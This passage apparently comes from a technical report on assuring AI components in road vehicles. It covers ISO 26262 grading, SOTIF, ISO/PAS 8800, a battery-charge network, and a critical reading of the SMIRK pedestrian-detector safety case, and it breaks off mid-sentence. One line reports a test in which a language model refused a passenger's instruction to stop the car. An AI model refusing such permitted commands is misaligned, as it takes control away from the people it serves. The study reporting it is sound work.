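The standard uses a lookup table to convert the scores into a grade, but adding them gives the same answer as long as no score is zero. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest grade. A total of 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", and carries no safety grade.

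Suppose the camera detector is in a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision, and its computer freezes as a pedestrian steps out. A collision at city speed could kill (severity 3), and cars meet pedestrians on most city trips (exposure 4). An attentive driver would normally brake in time (controllability 2). The total is 9, so the braking function needs ASIL C. Engineers could dispute each score, and moving any one by a point changes the grade.

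The grade determines which methods the standard recommends and how strongly. For example, the 2011 edition highly recommends graceful degradation for software that handles errors at ASIL C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at D.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines controllability by "the timely reactions of the driver", so the score cannot apply directly to a driverless car. One option is to give every hazard the worst controllability score, which would raise the example to ASIL D. They propose two additional measures for the standards committees to consider: how reliably the car can hand over to a backup system in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate its movements.

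### Rules written for code

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) made an early attempt to work out how much of the standard a neural network could satisfy. They sorted the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition lists for individual software units into three groups.

Some techniques apply unchanged. A tester can feed boundary values into a network as easily as into a program, and can inject faults by breaking the network's connections or altering its weights. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a colleague follows the code step by step. About 40% don't apply at all, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a trained model.

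Many of the lost techniques only guard against mistakes that programmers make in languages such as C, so that 40% is less serious than it sounds. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed defining each requirement by its purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clear enough for people to find bugs, so a standard could require clarity without naming the technique.

Two of the other problems they identified are more fundamental. ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, which nobody can write for "pedestrian". They suggested accepting partial specifications, such as a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. The standard also expects engineers to build software from small, separately testable units. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such units, and they recommended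 that the standard not encourage this design.

This analysis is nine years old, and ISO has since replaced the edition it examined. In a 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki proposed how to adapt the software part of the standard, requirement by requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 now has an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another on identifying software units within neural networks.

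BMW engineers, who had to get a real system approved, raise a more practical objection. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They think the biggest obstacle in ISO 26262 is its principle that engineers resolve every error they identify. In their example, a car must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Any current perception system will violate this requirement somewhere if it is tested enough. Engineers can make violations rarer but cannot eliminate them, and apart from random hardware failures, ISO 26262 has little room for a part that is expected to make occasional errors.

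### Danger without a fault

ISO 21448 was written for this kind of error. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and its central concept is the functional insufficiency. This can be a limit of the technology, such as a camera being blinded by low sun, or a gap in the specification, such as Cruise's pull-over rule, which made no exception for a person underneath the car.

An insufficiency can cause harm only when something activates it, which the standard calls the triggering condition. For the camera, this is low sun directly ahead. If a pedestrian is crossing at that moment, the car may not brake.

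The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in low sun | A pedestrian crosses at noon in clear weather |
| **Unknown** | A combination that nobody has thought of and the car handles badly | A combination that nobody has thought of and the car handles well |

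Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios with simulations, track tests and road driving. Once they find one, they can improve the sensor, change the software or keep the car out of that situation. The crash in Tempe seems to have made one such scenario known. No one can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the claim that few remain has to be statistical, which brings problems over mileage.

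The engineers must also decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. They may argue, for instance, that the new function is at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that the risk is as low as is reasonably practicable. They use this criterion to set a risk limit for the whole vehicle, then divide that limit into targets for the parts. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests this division for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it.

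### ISO/PAS 8800, step by step

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It was written for the car industry, but tractor makers, who work to ISO 25119, can borrow ideas from it. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

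In the camera detector, ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary code that resizes the images, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained network. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so the team responsible for the network receives its safety requirements from the engineers responsible for the vehicle.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through most of the remaining steps for a network that finds stop signs. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body. The vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The example leaves that number open and goes on to what the network must achieve:

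- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in at least 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A car at 50 km/h takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 170 pictures. If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could pass by finding the same nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and always missing the other, perhaps because a branch covers it. The limit on false detections would allow a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so later software has to filter them out. Hawkins notes that the system's designers must specify in how many frames each sign has to be detected. Safety depends on that rule at least as much as on the 95%.

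Hawkins next translates the requirements into something a developer can measure, a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. Mean average precision is a common score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network must maintain that minimum across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. A developer must then show that a network scoring 0.90 meets the three original requirements, which is not obvious for a composite score.

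The document requires every AI safety requirement to trace to either a request from the vehicle engineers or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the network meets its requirements only in some conditions, its developers must report this to the vehicle team, which might then keep the car out of heavy fog. Hawkins expects a real project to repeat the whole process many times. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, found that the car industry had not yet adopted iterative, data-driven processes of this kind.

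Data gets its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. Developers must analyse how a gap in the dataset could violate a safety requirement, and either prevent it or reduce its effect. In the example, the car will drive in Britain, but the 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that British roads don't have, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, and generate artificial pictures of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. They also check that the two cameras perform alike. The example doesn't mention that Germans drive on the right, so most roadside signs appear on the opposite side of the picture.

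For verification, separate staff assemble a new set of images, with extra images of extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard. Every test needs a pass mark, and developers must test the network alone and again inside the larger system. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good as a competent driver at spotting signs in fog, and reports that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is a setting in an image-processing tool, so someone would still have to relate it to visibility in metres and to what people can see at that distance.

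All this evidence supports an assurance argument, the part of the vehicle's safety case that concerns AI. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 treats building this argument as work that continues throughout the system's life. The argument's structure resembles that of AMLAS, the method mentioned earlier for safety arguments about learned components. Because ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, an outsider examines the argument only if a customer or an approval authority insists.

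In the last stage, operation, the manufacturer must collect data from the field, periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument and respond to unacceptable risks. It must also re-approve any modified AI system before releasing it. The Waymo update that sent cars past school buses shows why re-approval matters, although it helps only if the tests include the behaviour that the change disturbs.

### A learned battery gauge

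Researchers at RISE, a Swedish state-owned institute, have tried using ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together on something much simpler than a camera. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates an electric car's state of charge, or how full its battery is, from the battery's voltage, current and temperature. Conventional estimators count the charge flowing in and out, but batteries behave differently as they age and as temperatures change, and a network can learn some of these differences.

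If the network underestimates the charge, the car may keep charging a full battery. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction. The study identifies gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard and links it to such underestimates.

In the proposed design, a simple conventional monitor prevents this by watching voltage and temperature and blocking the network's output when it would be unsafe. The strict safety requirements under ISO 26262 can then apply to the monitor, because engineers know how to build something that simple to a high grade. Skoglund and colleagues stress that this works only if the monitor can intervene for every way the network might fail. Otherwise, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements.

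To find out which ones, they treated the estimator as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists the typical ways in which sensors fail: readings outside the valid range, constant offsets, values that get stuck, and oscillation. They assigned each protective measure to the monitor or to the network, which left the network with three jobs that need the ISO/PAS 8800 process:

- noticing during operation that its output has become stuck or is oscillating;
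- passing tests that compare its output with expected behaviour;
- responding properly to inputs outside the valid range.

They then tested the network's response to corrupted inputs. The computer stores each of the three inputs as 64 binary digits, or bits. The researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or at 1 throughout a full battery discharge, and compared the network's estimates with those it made from clean data. They left out the first two bits of each input, where a fault could crash the program. With two possible faults for each of the remaining 62 bits, they tested 372 faults across the three inputs.

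Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors, followed by faults in current and then temperature. One stuck bit in the voltage data made little difference until the charge fell below about 44%, after which the estimate was badly wrong. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, yet the temperature faults affected the estimates least. Evidently the network gives temperature little weight, which nobody could have learned from the input data alone.

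A simple range check would catch some of these faults, because the software scales every input to between 0 and 1. The bits that matter most set a number's size. If one of them sticks at 1 and alters an input between 0.25 and 1, the result always lands between 1 and 2. Bits stuck at 0 are worse because they shrink the number and leave it within the valid range. A voltage forced towards zero looks like a nearly empty battery, which could push the estimate in the dangerous direction. The study's error measure cannot confirm this because it does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

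The monitor also reads voltage. If the fault is in the voltage sensor or its wiring, the monitor may receive the same wrong value as the network, and both would fail together. This depends on where the two signals separate. The researchers conclude that detecting such faults with the monitor is critically important, but they leave testing it to future work.

The study is useful mainly as a demonstration of how to divide the responsibilities. It doesn't assign an ASIL or define how large an error is acceptable. The network, taken from earlier research, was trained on six discharge cycles of one type of cell, but the hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to carry over, which is plausible for stuck bits. Evidence about old or cold batteries would have to come from other tests.

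Even a complete version of the study would not solve the camera problem. The battery monitor can be simple because a conventional circuit can measure the signs of overheating. A monitor for the pedestrian detector would have to determine whether a person is there, which is the task that required the network in the first place.

### A component with no safety grade

The battery study starts with a component that everybody agrees can cause harm. Engineers can also overlook a component because it has no grade under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by safety engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyzes such a case.

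The car in the example has hands-off driving, which steers on motorways while the driver watches the road. The car offers this feature only when a perception component classifies the road as a motorway. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The driver accepts the offer, and the car computes a bad path and leaves its lane.

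Under ISO 26262, the engineers scored this event as severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2. The total is 6, so the component is rated QM. They reasoned that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448 requires engineers to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here, however rare the event is.

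The QM rating is also fragile, because one more point on any of the three scales would bring the total to 7 and the grade to ASIL A. Controllability seems the most likely to increase, since drivers with their hands in their laps need longer to react and may not know that the feature should be off on this road.

The paper then assumes that the remaining risk is too high, without calculating it, and derives requirements for the component. The component must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar. Its accuracy must fall by less than one percentage point when the satellite position is five metres off. It must compute, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If this confidence drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and slow down within a tenth of a second.

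The paper's numbers are illustrative, but they show how hard it is to write consistent requirements. One requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000, so the first condition would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one, unless errors are counted differently for each. The paper also suggests an overall limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so something else, mostly the driver, would have to stop 999 out of every 1,000 errors from becoming an undesired event.

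The argument holds despite these objections because one case in which a working component with no ASIL leads to a collision is enough to support it. Critics can fairly complain that almost everything meets the ISO 21448 test, since few driving functions have no potential to hurt anyone. But meeting the test only means that somebody must estimate the risk, and for many components that estimate will be short.

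A QM rating can also be reasonable. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system could jerk the wheel so hard that no driver could hold it. A simple limit on steering force, built to ASIL D, prevents this. The remaining failure is a gentle drift out of the lane, which the driver can correct, so the lane-keeping function itself is rated QM. Engineers using ISO 21448 might then allow one such drift per 1,000 hours. By the formula from the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred test cars could drive in a week. Once the driver stops watching the road, even a gentle drift can kill, so the tolerable rate falls far below what a test fleet can demonstrate.

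### Who sets the threshold

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on how often a learned component may be wrong. According to its introduction, this is because AI has too many uses in cars, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own safety argument, with its own targets.

This defence is sound as far as a single accuracy figure is concerned. The detector in the earlier example, which misses one person in a thousand, was far too unreliable when it encountered one pedestrian an hour. In a system that works only in motorway traffic jams and encounters a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, the same detector would produce one dangerous miss every ten million hours. How much error is tolerable also depends on what else could catch it, such as a second sensor or a driver. A limit on missed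 pedestrians would be meaningless for the battery gauge.

According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. They say those two standards don't provide a way to do this for cars that drive without supervision. Engineers who follow all three documents may therefore still have to devise the most important calculation themselves.

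BMW's answer is to measure the parts separately and combine the results mathematically. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about

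(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or one encounter in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the calculation reduces the testing a hundredfold.

Nearly all of that reduction in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds all three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, and nine times out of ten the 1,000 test encounters would include no such case. Werling and colleagues make the assumption only for a first analysis, and their full framework has a separate step for dependent failures. Even so, the approach shows that a manufacturer can produce a justified number for a specific function, which is what ISO's defence requires.

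### New kinds of model, and a revision

ISO also states that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods, "e.g. deep neural networks". This keeps it from going out of date quickly, but the pedestrian detector is a deep neural network, so its makers get principles and lists of possible measures rather than a procedure.

The gap is wider for language models, which some developers want to use to interpret passengers' commands and control the car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 30 spoken commands in an open-source driving system. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answered in under a tenth of a second, while others took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment, its term for whether a system behaves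 as people intend. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also has no control over the model's training data, so it can hardly follow the data life cycle described above.

Since February 10, 2026, ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. It dropped two earlier proposals for new versions, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in March. In October it registered two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, both meant to become full International Standards. Part 1 will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology. Further parts are to refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Since June, the same committee has also been working on a companion report applying the current document to automotive examples.

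Both new standards are registered projects that do not yet have a committee draft. If they take the usual three years or so, they will be published around the end of 2029, a year before the current document has to lapse.

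## SMIRK: a published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each manufacturer builds its own safety argument for a learned component, and manufacturers rarely publish it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a public safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. RISE, the Swedish institute behind the battery study, developed SMIRK over two years with Lund University and four engineering firms. The code and the 185 GB of images are also public.

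SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It is valuable because outsiders can redo the calculations in its published safety case, and some of the numbers do not support the conclusion.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

The system has a radar and a forward-facing camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit each one if both kept their course and speed. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. The network is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object detector, with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network finds a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power only if the object passes two more checks.

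One check, called an out-of-distribution check, tests whether the object resembles the training data. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses a cropped picture of the object into 1,024 numbers, then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Because it learned from the pedestrians in the training data, it should rebuild similar figures well and unfamiliar objects badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the software does not brake. The other check applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly.

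The out-of-distribution check can therefore only prevent braking. It is meant to keep the car from braking hard for a traffic cone, and it relies on a driver who is watching the road. A driverless tractor would instead have to stop when the check rejected an object. Once the check has rejected an object, later images cannot reinstate it. The developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

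SMIRK's developers kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as they could. It is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of SMIRK's requirements.

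### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, the University of York's method, which has six stages. The stages together require 34 items, including documents, datasets and test results. Teams are expected to return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

The first stage, scoping, connects the component to the hazards of the whole vehicle. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, that person may die, although the driver can still brake. The system may also brake for nothing, which the developers call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. They concluded that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Developers using AMLAS assume that such vehicle-level requirements are correct and leave their justification to the safety case for the whole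 vehicle.

In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into properties they can measure in a network. SMIRK has six performance requirements, such as a limit on how often it may miss someone, and four robustness requirements. To meet the robustness requirements, the detector must work throughout the ODD, whatever the person's size, appearance or upright pose. People sitting or lying on the road are excluded. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the specification line by line, and the developers corrected it.

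The third stage concerns data, which under AMLAS should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The simulator had eight human figures: three men and three women in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. The team simulated each figure crossing or walking along the road in 616 scenarios, at various speeds, angles and distances. It also made 100 runs with a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder as examples of objects that should not trigger braking.

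The developers then divided the images by figure. Two men and a woman went into the training data, another man and woman into the developers' own tests, and the last woman, the boy and the construction worker into the final verification. This is a stricter test than mixing the images, because the network has to recognise figures that were not in its training data, but it leaves only three figures to train on. The developers compared the mix of ages and sexes with Swedish accident statistics, but only for all eight figures together, and the training data contain no child.

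In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers trained the detector for ten passes through the data. They set the minimum confidence score for reporting a pedestrian to give about one false detection per thousand images on part of the development data.

AMLAS requires the fifth stage, verification, to use people and data independent of the development. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner firm, who had not helped build the network tested it on 208,884 images of the three reserved figures and two reserved shapes.

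The last stage, deployment, tests the component inside the complete system. The team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated them with every number randomly shifted by up to 10%. AMLAS also calls for a log of known erroneous behaviour, so that engineers can design the rest of the vehicle to cope with it.

### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Borg and colleagues present the argument as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, a claim is a goal, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Assumptions, justifications and context are attached at the side. Written out in words, the part about verification looks roughly like this:

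- **Goal:** The network meets its safety requirements.
  - **Goal:** Its verification was independent of its development. **Solution:** the verification log.
  - **Strategy:** Argue from tests. **Justification:** formal methods are less mature for a network as complex as YOLOv5.
    - **Goal:** The network meets the requirements on the verification data.
      - **Goal:** The test results satisfy every requirement. **Solution:** the verification results.
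      - **Goal:** The verification data are sufficient for the ODD. **Solution:** the verification log.
      - **Goal:** The test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. **Solution:** the verification log.

A critic can now point to the exact goal they doubt. The last goal is easy for SMIRK to meet because the simulator is the platform it operates on, but it would be one of the hardest for a real car.

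GSN is less useful for judging whether the evidence is good enough. Chen and colleagues point out that it organises arguments without validating their content, and that teams sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. The partners reviewed SMIRK in workshops and the paper was peer reviewed, but no approval authority was involved.

### What the tests found

The verification tests gave these results for four of the six performance requirements:

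| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

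SMIRK easily met the other two requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time available.

The detector alone produced too many false detections, a problem the developers had already noticed in their own tests. Adding the out-of-distribution check solved this by rejecting every geometric shape. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets all its requirements.

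It does so only because the limit in the fourth row changed. The specification allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to have two or more misses, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the check, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Neither version of SMIRK therefore meets every requirement as written.

Some of the other figures make the system look worse than it is. The 94.4%, for example, is a share of all images, including those with nobody in them. The complete system detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one.

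A detection counts as false if the network's box overlaps too little with the true outline box, even if the network has found a real person. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it must be at least 0.5. Most of the remaining false detections were badly drawn boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been the right response.

### From the hazard to a construction worker

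The safety case links the hazard of missing a pedestrian to a series of requirements and a test result. The first requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent. To support this, the detector must identify pedestrians once the radar gives a time to collision of less than four seconds, with a limit of 7% missed within 50 metres. A table links that limit to the data requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. In testing, the detector had 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2%.

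This is well within the limit, but the misses are very unevenly distributed. The detector alone missed a person in 165 of those images. The out-of-distribution check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these involved the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The complete system missed the worker in roughly 9% of those, which is over the limit.

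Borg and colleagues repeated the calculation for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and children passed with 0.81% missed. They don't give the equivalent figure for the worker or list the problem in the log of erroneous behaviour. The check probably rejected the worker because work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore. If so, it worked as designed, since it is meant to reject anything unfamiliar, but it rejected a person. Since rejections are permanent, a single one disables automatic braking for that person until the car is within 10 metres, if not altogether.

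People partly outside the picture were also hard to detect. The complete system found them in only 78% of images. SMIRK should have a separate requirement for these cases, which it currently lacks, because someone stepping into view close to the car is a well-known cause of accidents.

In the system tests, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original 58 km/h. This is odd because firm braking should have roughly halved its speed. Both tests count as passes because SMIRK is required to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

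SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian runs, including the randomly shifted repeats. If the scenarios were a random sample of encounters, the formula for failure-free testing (three divided by the number of trials) would put the failure rate below about 6%. The team instead chose them to cover every pair of conditions, which is useful for finding faults but not for estimating how often they occur.

### What the results leave open

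A missed image is harmless if the system finds the person in the next one, so it matters whether misses come singly or in runs. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images. If the misses were independent, about one five-image sequence in 50,000 would contain two or more. The actual figure was about one in 760, roughly 70 times as many. This is unsurprising, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a person in one tends to miss them in the next.

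SMIRK's requirement for five-image sequences is one of its better ideas because it measures this clustering. But five images cover only half a second of an approach that lasts up to four seconds. The most useful number would be the share of encounters in which the system fails to recognise the person in time to stop.

The limits have a weak basis. The 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which uses it in an example of how to word a requirement. SMIRK's developers confirmed that their system could achieve it and that it worked in the simulator, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injuries. AMLAS calls for explicit criteria for acceptable risk, such as a comparison with an existing system, but leaves the vehicle's safety engineers to supply them. SMIRK's hazard analysis describes the risks only in words, so it gave no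 number from which to derive a limit. Whether missing 7% is acceptable depends on how often the driver also fails to react, which nobody estimated.

The biggest gap is between the simulator and a real road. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery stays the same unless a developer changes it, and the car stood still while the team recorded the images. The network learned what is not a pedestrian from empty road and a few cylinders. A real country road has deer, postboxes and road signs, so a false-detection rate measured on cubes and pyramids is very weak evidence about ghost braking there. The simulator also gives every pedestrian the same radar signature.

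Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change the most. In their earlier work, very similar scenarios produced considerably different results in two simulators, which is a reason for caution. The safety case supports a claim about one simulated road, and a carmaker would need new evidence for anything beyond it.

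### Arguments that look for their own weaknesses

AMLAS has places for test results and known errors, but SMIRK's diagrams contain no explicit objections. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, think a safety case should include them. They worry about confirmation bias, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence as supporting it. They want developers to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) as systematically as they search for hazards.

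A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts a claim, such as the 9% of images of the construction worker that the system missed. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't establish the claim, such as the use of simulated images to support a claim about real roads. The developers must answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. For the construction worker, they might train the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing and repeat the tests.

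If a doubt about a safety case cannot be fully removed, somebody has to decide whether to accept what remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under Assurance 2.0, a case fails if nobody can eliminate or mitigate a significant doubt, and that the method leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for such decisions.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss is

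(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near 1 means strong evidence, and a value near 0 means the evidence is almost worthless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector that works well on real roads has a 95% chance of passing SMIRK's simulated tests, and one that works badly there has an 80% chance. The weight of a pass is then 0.15 / 1.75, or about 0.09. For the narrower claim that the detector works on simulated roads, one that works badly there might have only a 5% chance of passing, and the same pass would have a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and say that rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are already useful.

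It is hard to know when to stop searching for defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the identified defeaters the developers have resolved. If they have resolved nine out of ten, the count doesn't show how serious the tenth is or how many others nobody has thought of.

Chen and colleagues likewise find that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that an argument covers everything relevant. For self-driving cars, they divide the work into requirements, testing and operation after release, and examine each under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. With such a checklist, someone would probably have asked about work clothes, though no checklist can guarantee it.

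Language models can also propose objections. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 such objections, written for the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection to the cruise control is that its developers may be unable to predict failures of a learned sensing system if they have not analysed how it works internally. That is true of almost every neural network, so engineers would learn more from an objection about a specific situation they could test. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each objection and how it was handled, because adding these details to the diagrams soon makes them unreadable.

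### Other kinds of learning and newer templates

AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, as SMIRK's detector did. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, so there is no fixed set of correct answers to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for such systems. It keeps the six stages, but the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three datasets.

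The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The verification team first tested it with objects placed at random, then with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle.

| Result | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
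|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements in the harder ones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage. With only 250 trials, the drop in completed missions could easily be chance. The time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a failure. The vehicle's pass on that requirement in the general tests is also doubtful, because an average of 15.5 steps can include many missions with more than 20. As with SMIRK's construction worker, the failure showed up only when someone examined a difficult group of cases separately.

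Others have tried to make safety cases easier to reuse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) already included a standard pattern for raising a defeater and recording the response. Lee and colleagues offer a more general set of building blocks, classified by the type of claim, argument and evidence. SMIRK's argument is mainly demonstrative, since it shows that test results meet stated limits. A comparative argument would show that the system is no worse than an existing one, such as an ordinary emergency-braking system.

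Their patterns also cover systems that change after release, a topic SMIRK's safety case leaves to future work. However, their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) instead covers driving systems that combine vision, language and action in one model. A team can use a template to see that it needs evidence about its data, but it still has to decide how much is enough.

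### What formal verification proves

SMIRK's developers relied on tests because they considered formal methods too immature for their network. These methods use mathematics to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, whereas a test covers one input at a time. If the proof fails, a verification tool may produce a counterexample, an input that causes the wrong behaviour.

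According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the most widely studied property is local robustness. The engineer starts with an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and chooses a small number ε. The tool then tries to prove that

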